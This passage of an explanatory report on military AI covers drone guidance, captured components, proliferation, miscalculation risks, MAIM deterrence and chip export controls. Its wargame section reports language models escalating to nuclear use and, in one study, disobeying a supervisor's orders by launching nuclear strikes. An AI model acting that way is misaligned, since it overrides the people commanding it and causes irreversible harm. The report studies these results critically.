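None of these accounts describes a trial that sent the same drones against the same targets with and without guidance. CSIS adds that a hit can mean landing within a "reasonable radius". Ten hits out of ten is not conclusive, because a system that hits three times in four would do this in about one in 18 such tests. It is also a little suspicious that the official predicted 80 per cent before guided drones were common and that later claims gave the same number.

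Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer with no product to sell, flew FPV drones in Ukraine for six months from late 2024. He reported in an essay for War on the Rocks that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit the intended target, or 20 to 30 per cent counting missions that the team called off.

The saving from guidance depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose a drone costs $500 and the guidance module $70:

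- Without guidance, at a 15 per cent hit rate: $500 ÷ 0.15 = about $3,300 per hit
- Without guidance, at a 40 per cent hit rate: $500 ÷ 0.40 = $1,250 per hit
- With guidance, at a 75 per cent hit rate: $570 ÷ 0.75 = $760 per hit

Guidance cuts the cost in both cases, by more than three-quarters in one and by less than half in the other. The cost may hardly matter to a pilot facing heavy jamming. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex says his team could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank in a 20-kilometre strike without the software.

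### What captured drones contain

Conflict Armament Research, a British group that documents weapons in war zones, has taken apart wreckage in Ukraine since before the full-scale invasion. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) presents the group's findings on 20 Shahed-type drones from 2022 to 2024. The investigators recorded nearly 2,000 components and identified the brand of more than 1,400. All but 15 of those came from companies based in 13 countries other than Russia and Iran. One drone that fell in April 2023 contained a Chinese part made that January.

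Most of these parts are ordinary electronics such as voltage regulators, antennas and processors. The investigators found no evidence that the manufacturers had shipped them directly to the weapon makers. Parts usually left legitimate trade further down the supply chain, often at a distributor. A chip's brand doesn't show which country it was made in, and some of the parts were counterfeit. The team examined only the debris that Ukrainian authorities could give it.

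Ukraine's military intelligence agency has catalogued 5,534 foreign components in 190 Russian weapons, according to DroneXL (2026). The agency publishes its list partly to embarrass suppliers and win tighter sanctions, but an independent investigation also found mostly foreign parts in the Geran-2 drone. OCCRP, a network of journalists, identified hundreds of the drone's parts and found only a few dozen of Russian origin, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components*. The agency has since counted 93 foreign electronic parts in the new jet-powered Geran-5, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*.

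Russia can replace foreign parts with enough effort. In a Kh-69 cruise missile that Conflict Armament Research examined in August 2024, 29 per cent of the components made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 per cent of those made in 2023. But Russia fires far fewer of these missiles than drones. Ukraine also depends on foreign parts, and to some extent it buys from the same industry as Russia. Its drones use Chinese chips, motors, magnets and batteries, and China has restricted exports of some of them.

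### Robots on land and at sea

Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry supplies and bring back the wounded. Fedorov, who was still minister at the time, said they had completed more than 7,000 missions in January 2026. They can also fight. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, all steered remotely by people, attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry.

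A ground robot needs more help with navigation than an aircraft because mud, craters and fallen branches obstruct it, and rises in the ground weaken its radio signal. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a mission in which a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer Tencore tested AI navigation to address these problems. According to the headline, it was the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground robot. The test provides little evidence about autonomous attack, because navigation is a separate function from choosing whom to shoot.

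Robots have changed the balance more clearly at sea. Ukraine lost most of its navy early in the war. It then built low, fast, uncrewed boats and steered them into Russian warships, sinking the missile corvette *Ivanovets* in February 2024. Together with missile strikes, these attacks pushed most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea and helped reopen Ukraine's export route. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that the boats denied the sea to a much stronger enemy but did not give Ukraine control of it.

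### How the weapons reach new users

The simplest route is a sale between governments. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted aircraft that carries guided bombs, costs about $5 million, and more than 30 countries have ordered it. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian armour in 2020, which made both countries' drones more attractive to other buyers.

A buyer may then learn to make the weapon itself. Iranian Shahed drones first appeared in Ukraine in September 2022, and by July 2023 Conflict Armament Research had examined two Russian-made versions. Russia also changed suppliers. Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* cites a Ukrainian officer who found that a Chinese engine, almost identical to a German design, had replaced the Iranian one. An American company also modelled its LUCAS drone on the Shahed, and US Central Command announced its first squadron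 of them in December 2025.

Armed groups can buy small drones commercially. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Groups usually need a state sponsor to get larger drones. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research concluded that the Qasef-1 drones it had examined came from Iran, although Yemen's Houthi movement claimed to have developed the model itself. The Houthis later built up their own drone assembly with Iranian help. In June 2024 they crippled the cargo ship *Tutor* with an explosive boat, and the ship sank days later. The next month one of their drones killed a man in Tel Aviv. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed militia in Iraq had killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a drone.

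Sudan's army, which has fought the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023, has flown Iranian and Turkish drones. The paramilitaries have long-range Chinese models, which many investigators believe came through the United Arab Emirates, though the Emirates deny arming them. Both sides have also dropped munitions from small quadcopters. In May 2025 the paramilitaries' drones hit fuel depots and the airport in Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital, hundreds of kilometres from the front. In September a drone attack on a mosque in El Fasher killed more than 70 people. There is no good evidence that any of these drones chose its own target, and remotely piloted drones were enough to reach places the front line had once protected.

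### Did a drone act alone in Libya?

In spring 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported in March 2021 that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and fleeing fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. The panel added that such weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, and newspapers soon reported the first killing by an autonomous robot.

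The panel itself named no victim of an autonomous attack and did not explain how it knew what mode the drones were in. A drone with terminal guidance can also attack without a data connection, after a person has chosen the target. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the Kargu-2's machine learning. After the panel's account caused alarm, STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. STM had a commercial motive for both claims.

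Wreckage can prove that a Kargu-2 drone was present. To prove that the drone selected the target itself, an investigator would need its settings and flight log, or the operator's recordings. The explosion may destroy the log, and the recordings belong to the side that launched the attack. The Libyan case establishes that a weapon with advertised autonomous functions reached a country under embargo, but it is not known whether the weapon ever chose a person to attack.

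Newer claims have the same problem. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* of 5 December 2026 reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that steer themselves, and that some Russian designs can also find, select and attack targets without an operator. Engineers can test a captured drone for that ability, but it is much harder to show that a drone used it in a particular attack.

### Why cheap drones have not won the war

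Cheap drones do not appear to be decisive on their own, since the Russian and Ukrainian armies have millions of them and neither has broken through. Russian advances largely stalled in 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent. Drones make it deadly to move in the open, which mostly helps the defender. A Ukrainian tank commander told Reuters that he keeps his T-72 hidden under netting and uses it as artillery. The military analyst Rob Lee still thinks it is too early to write off tanks, because the next invention could let armies manoeuvre again. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* describes Ukrainian units that are beginning to work out new ways to attack with several arms together.

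The front in Ukraine is also unusual because neither air force controls the sky above it. Kostiuk and colleagues warn NATO countries against treating small drones as a replacement for air power. Defences can stop slower drones when they have enough warning. Israel says that none of the approximately 170 drones Iran launched at it in April 2024 got through. But stopping them took aircraft from several countries, and Ukraine has had to find cheaper defences against nightly attacks, including nets over roads and small drones that ram larger ones.

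Using these weapons in large numbers requires people and supplies. A soldier may learn to use a guidance module in an afternoon, but a drone unit also needs engineers, reconnaissance crews and people to maintain its radio links. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainians see no way to shorten the training for these roles. Dependence on a distant supplier can also cause problems. In November 2026, new speed limits on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed.

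These limits affect armed groups most. A militia with fifty drones can set fire to a refinery or close an airport for a day, but holding a front as Ukraine does takes thousands of drones a day, and so far only states have managed to supply that many.

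## Does the competition make war by miscalculation more likely?

A government miscalculates when it starts or escalates a war because of a false belief about what a rival can do, intends to do or has just done. Each side's defensive purchases already look threatening to the other, a problem known as the security dilemma. Military AI could add to the danger by leaving less time for decisions, hiding part of each side's strength, giving a government a reason to strike before it falls behind, or causing accidents that look like attacks. No known war has begun in any of these ways because of AI, so most of the evidence comes from older crises and from games.

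### Decisions at machine speed

Suppose two fleets face each other, and each has software that is allowed to fire on an approaching drone without human approval. One side's software misidentifies a patrol as an attack and fires, the other side's software fires back, and both navies lose ships before either government learns of it. This can happen only if both governments have allowed software to open fire and neither can stop it in time.

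An accident of this kind happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another's sales. The Chicago futures exchange's computers stopped the fall there by automatically pausing trading for five seconds. No equivalent authority could impose a pause on rival navies. Weapons have also made errors too quickly for their crews to correct. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified a British jet and an American jet as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

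Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI can speed up an escalating exchange and flood leaders with more information than they can absorb. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for linking its sensors and commanders, which relies on AI to analyse incoming data, also covers nuclear command and communications. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

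Faster analysis can also slow a crisis down. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that quicker warning could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. This works only if they use the extra minutes to check the warning instead of launching sooner. In the war in Iran, which two governments had started deliberately, American forces used the time they saved to hit more targets.

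### Misjudging what a rival has

In the late 1950s American forecasters expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs helped correct this forecast, and in September 1961 an intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. By then the United States had sped up its own missile programmes.

Analysts can count launchers in satellite images, but the images don't show how good a rival's AI models are or whether its army knows how to use them. A government that overestimates a rival may arm hastily or strike early, while one that underestimates a rival may start a war it expects to win quickly, as Russia did in Ukraine in 2022.

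CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a test of this mechanism with human players. People with at least ten years of national security experience managed a crisis between nuclear powers, and the organisers varied what the players knew about the rival's use of AI. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies. A game doesn't carry the stakes of a real crisis, but the result counts against the idea that uncertainty about AI is enough to make officials reckless.

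AI could also reduce the uncertainty by finding things in satellite images that analysts miss. This would help calm a crisis if the images showed that a rival was not mobilising, but not if they revealed where it had hidden its nuclear missiles, because those missiles deter an attack only if they can survive one. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press to argue that machine learning suits the search for mobile launchers because it is good at picking a faint signal out of noise.

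An attacker would have to find nearly all of them. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker can find and destroy each one with the same probability, independently of the rest:

- At 90 per cent each, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.
- At 99 per cent each, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent.

Few leaders would risk an attack at the first figure, and submarines would make success even less likely. But the country with the launchers doesn't know which figure applies. If it fears the second, it may disperse its missiles or put them on alert during a crisis, and the other side could mistake that for preparation to attack.

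### Striking before it is too late

In July 1914 some German generals favoured war partly because they expected that by about 1917 Russia would be too strong to beat. A government that attacks for this reason must believe that its rival's lead would last and that war now would prevent it with bearable losses. This fear doesn't always lead to an attack. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but decided against it.

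The belief that a lead in AI could be decisive is more dangerous than the leads themselves, which have so far been short. A president who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument that even a small lead could become decisive has a motive to attack, whether or not the argument is right. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is what drives an all-out race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds another motive, the fear that a rival will build a system it can't control.

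No government is known to have gone to war to stop a rival's AI project. Iran's stated reason for hitting Amazon's site in Bahrain was current military work, not future AI.

### Accidents that look like attacks

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm.

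Even a very good warning program will produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. If it checks its data once a minute and is wrong once in a million checks, it will raise a false alarm about every two years. Petrov had reason to distrust his system because it was new, but an officer whose AI has been right about everything else might find it harder to doubt an alarm.

A weapons accident can also be mistaken for an attack. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India blamed a technical malfunction two days later, and Pakistan did not retaliate. An accident leads to war only if the country it hits believes the launch was ordered, rejects the explanation and responds with force before learning more. India and Pakistan were not in an acute crisis that week, and one missile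 is an unlikely way to begin a war. A swarm of drones that crossed a border by mistake would look more deliberate, and the country that launched it would hold the evidence of a software fault and have an interest in claiming one.

### When a machine is lost instead of a crew

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have found it much harder to cancel the strike.

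In games that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran for "Wargame of Drones" (2022), national security professionals retaliated less forcefully after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, but they were also more willing to send drones on risky missions. Uncrewed weapons could therefore cause more incidents while making each one easier to settle. The benefit disappears when a drone kills people. After a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

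### Language models as national leaders

A *wargame* is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to play the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, tested five models as leaders of invented countries. All five escalated, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4, are now dated, so the study is mainly of historical interest. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz summarise, found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not prevent it, and models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

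Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most discussed recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 possible actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

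At least one side used *tactical* nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a side threatened a *strategic* strike on the enemy's homeland. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
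| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a harsher one. The opponent saw the harsher action but not that it was accidental. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat or a demonstration, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

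Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more willing to escalate. It was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games that ended on a known turn, it won 75 per cent, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond a strategic threat. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

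The scoring may explain much of the result. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that was good at the game would therefore learn to escalate, whether or not it was otherwise inclined toward nuclear war.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a different result from Payne's. Their AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and they can't tell which difference from Payne's design explains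 the result. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports another set of runs, in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining.

In the largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used separate questions instead of games. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 questions, then asked each one five times to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

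The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the two countries' policies.

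### What a simulated crisis can show

The rates of nuclear use in these studies range from under 2 per cent of answers to 95 per cent of games. These figures aren't directly comparable, since a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons, but the spread shows how much the results depend on a study's design. None of the studies estimates the chance of a real nuclear war. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that a game between models produces data about models, whereas people play wargames to study human judgement. They suspect that models escalate because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and because governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson's peaceful games suggest this can't be the whole explanation.

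Real leaders have advisers and allies, can ask for more intelligence, and may be afraid. Wargames with human players can change people's minds. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a nuclear exchange that shocked the participants, and the game helped move US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

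The simulations are more useful as tests of software that might advise a commander. An officer who asks a model once sees only one answer and can't tell that another run might have recommended the opposite. In *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues for using open-ended games only for such stress tests. He warns that when a language model both plays a country and decides what happens next, whatever it writes becomes fact in the simulation. A better experiment would give human teams the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and call for research that collects them.

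### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One proposal would use the temptation to strike early to encourage restraint. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and they propose organising these threats into a system of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

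The argument starts from *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might invent weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure them. The rivals could sabotage the project first, because leading AI projects depend on huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, a fragile supply of chips, and companies whose security is often poor. Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then bombing. A state that expected sabotage would hold back. The main trigger for sabotage would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI carries out AI research without people.

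The name MAIM echoes *mutual assured destruction*, the condition in which each nuclear power can devastate the other even after being attacked, so neither dares to attack. Both systems are meant to keep the peace by leaving each side vulnerable. But under nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

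#### Where is the red line?

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence depends on a nuclear explosion being unmistakable and retaliation being nearly certain, and that MAIM has no equivalent of either. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, which favours an international halt to advanced AI research, also finds the red lines unclear. David Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone had time to respond.

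Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down. That example is weak evidence, since rivals may have other reasons to leave the grid alone. A recursion is also likely to happen gradually, as a company's researchers hand over one task after another to AI, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether it had begun.

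#### Can rivals see each other's progress?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that stable deterrence by sabotage requires each side to be able to see and disrupt the other's work. Some of that work is hard to see, since satellite photographs do not show improvements in training methods. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal allows, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that states would recognise the critical threshold in time.

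Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan would improve visibility through inspections and other checks. The first point is fair, but a policy of attacking on the basis of an estimate makes errors in that estimate much more harmful.

#### Would sabotage start the war it is meant to prevent?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, warn of premature attacks based on bad intelligence. They also doubt that the threat would deter, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let V be the value of winning the race, L the further loss a state suffers if rivals stop it, and p the chance that they do. If staying out is worth nothing, the threat deters only when p is greater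 than V ÷ (V + L):

- If the state loses only money and equipment worth a tenth of the prize, p must exceed 91 per cent.
- If it faces nuclear retaliation ten times as bad as the prize is good, p need only exceed 9 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can keep increasing the penalties, and that threats are useful even against a state that presses on, because they would slow it down, push it towards safer methods and reveal its intentions. Heavier penalties, however, mean moving towards physical attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but also warns that if AI projects became secure against hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

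States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear project, and the United States later used cyberattacks against Iran and North Korea. Only North Korea had nuclear weapons at the time, and none of the three had an arsenal like China's. Iran is a discouraging precedent, because years of sabotage and the air strikes of June 2025 did not prevent the larger war of 2026.

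Other RAND researchers propose reducing the incentive to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurances, along with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry robust enough to withstand an attack or a rival's breakthrough, much as protected nuclear forces made the Cold War more stable. This conflicts directly with MAIM, under which data centres must stay vulnerable and heavy protection counts as a provocation. If the first superintelligence would give its owner permanent control, protecting data centres could help a state seize it, but if a lead would soon fade, leaving them exposed would invite attacks over a danger that did not exist.

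## Can a state keep computing power out of a rival's armed forces?

A government that fears a rival's data centres can block sales of the chips that go into them, which carries less risk of war than sabotage. An *export control* is a national rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or requires a licence for it. A state can impose one without its rival's consent and without inspecting foreign bases, because it polices its own companies. But the control fails if another country sells the same thing. Officials also have to decide in advance which products to control, which is difficult when banks and armies buy the same computers.

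### The Cold War committee

From 1950, the United States and its allies agreed on bans on sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal organisation. Members kept common lists of restricted goods, and a company that wanted to sell a listed item needed an exception, which any member could block.

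CoCom was only as strict as its members wanted it to be. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, it was not based on a treaty, and only the United States, of its 17 members, controlled what buyers later resold. By the 1970s European computer makers wanted to sell to the East. The limit on computer speed was partly a diplomatic compromise. To keep Britain in the system, Washington let it sell slower computers to the East but strictly controlled the faster ones, according to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*.

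The best-known breach of CoCom's export controls came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union banned milling machines and the computers to run them. American officials said the machines helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. Soviet engineers also copied IBM's computers, but their industry stayed years behind. It is hard to say how much of that delay CoCom caused, because the Soviet planned economy was slow to produce electronics of any kind.

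CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and decides by consensus, so it is poorly suited to restricting a rival. To restrict chipmaking machines, the United States has instead dealt directly with the Netherlands and Japan, which make most of the machines not made in the United States.

### Supercomputer limits that kept moving

In the 1990s the United States set its limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. About 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, faced the strictest limits short of an embargo. The table gives the speed above which a sale to them needed a licence, according to White House announcements and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress:

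| Date of change | Military buyer (MTOPS) | Civilian buyer (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit on computing power for military buyers rose 95-fold in six years. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) recorded a change to a new unit, Weighted TeraFLOPS.

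The 1996 export rules left sellers to find out whether a buyer was military. According to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, companies exported several computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user in 1997 without a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) counts 17 computers that exporters sent illegally. Congress responded with a law, *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, that gave officials a chance to object before any computer above 2,000 MTOPS went to these countries. By August 1999 they had approved 4,092 computers, including 1,924 for China. GAO found that only 141 had needed a licence.

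Ordinary products soon passed the limit. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, and the company advertised it with pictures of tanks. Buyers could also link several permitted machines into a *cluster* that shared one calculation. GAO's *Export Controls* reported that clusters of uncontrolled computers built from common parts reached 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. It concluded that a limit on individual machines could not work.

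The Bush administration justified the 2002 increase by predicting that systems with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available, as IT World Canada reported. GAO was not convinced and asked for a more thorough analysis in *Export Controls* (2002). It had already disputed the claim that foreign suppliers would fill any gap. In 1998 its staff found that the restricted countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else, and that American makers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors (testimony summarised in *Export Controls*). Clustering undermined the controls, which might otherwise have lasted longer.

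GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported to Congress that the executive branch had also never clearly stated which security interests each performance limit protected. Without that explanation, officials had little to base the limits on except the performance of computers about to go on sale.

The PlayStation 2 was an extreme case of this problem. According to Hong (2000), in *Loosened Controls*, Japan's trade ministry restricted exports of Sony's games console in early March 2000 because of its encryption, then tightened the rules in April over fears that its parts could be used in weapons. The console processed high-quality images quickly, as a missile guidance system does, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Within days the ministry simplified the procedure. "It is, after all, a general-purpose product," said the minister,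 Takashi Fukaya, as quoted in DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?*. Sony went on to sell more than 150 million of the consoles, too many for any licensing office to track.

### Chips designed to pass the rules

The current American controls began on 7 October 2022 and cover both AI chips and the equipment for making them. They rate chips mainly by *total processing performance* (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

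At first, US export rules required a licence to sell a chip to China only if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the full processing speed of its A100 and H100, cut their data links to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for about two months to train V3, the basis of the reasoning model it released in January 2025.

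In October 2023 the government dropped the test for link speed and added one for *performance density*, the TPP divided by the chip's area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, below the relevant limit of 2,400, and a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The rule was written with training in mind, but the H20 is a good chip for inference. It has only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed, but its memory is faster, and running a large model often depends more on memory than on processing.

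President Trump's administration required a licence to export the H20 in April 2025 and began to ease this restriction that July. After a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Since January 2026 officials have reviewed H200 applications case by case, and a 25 per cent tariff applies when the chips pass through the United States from the factory in Taiwan (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

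Until 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. A company in Beijing could use chips over the internet that belonged to a data centre in Malaysia. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect that day, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country more than 12 million TPP in total. That is the combined score of about 760 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the military reason: rented chips can train and run models that help to develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. The rule exempts the programs that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

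Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because officials see a higher risk that chips will be passed on from there. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the seller reports the sale. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit also covers linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between buildings. In principle, this closes the loophole that clusters opened in the 1990s.

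### What China may buy in late 2026

| Product | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 and similar older chips | American licence case by case; China also restricts imports |
| Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation | Not available under the case-by-case policy |
| Rented computing abroad above 12 million TPP | Licence case by case |
| The most advanced chipmaking machines | Not available |

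American officials approved far more chips than China received. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the government approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)). The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies, though Tencent has called its listing a mistake. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people as saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the licensing bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

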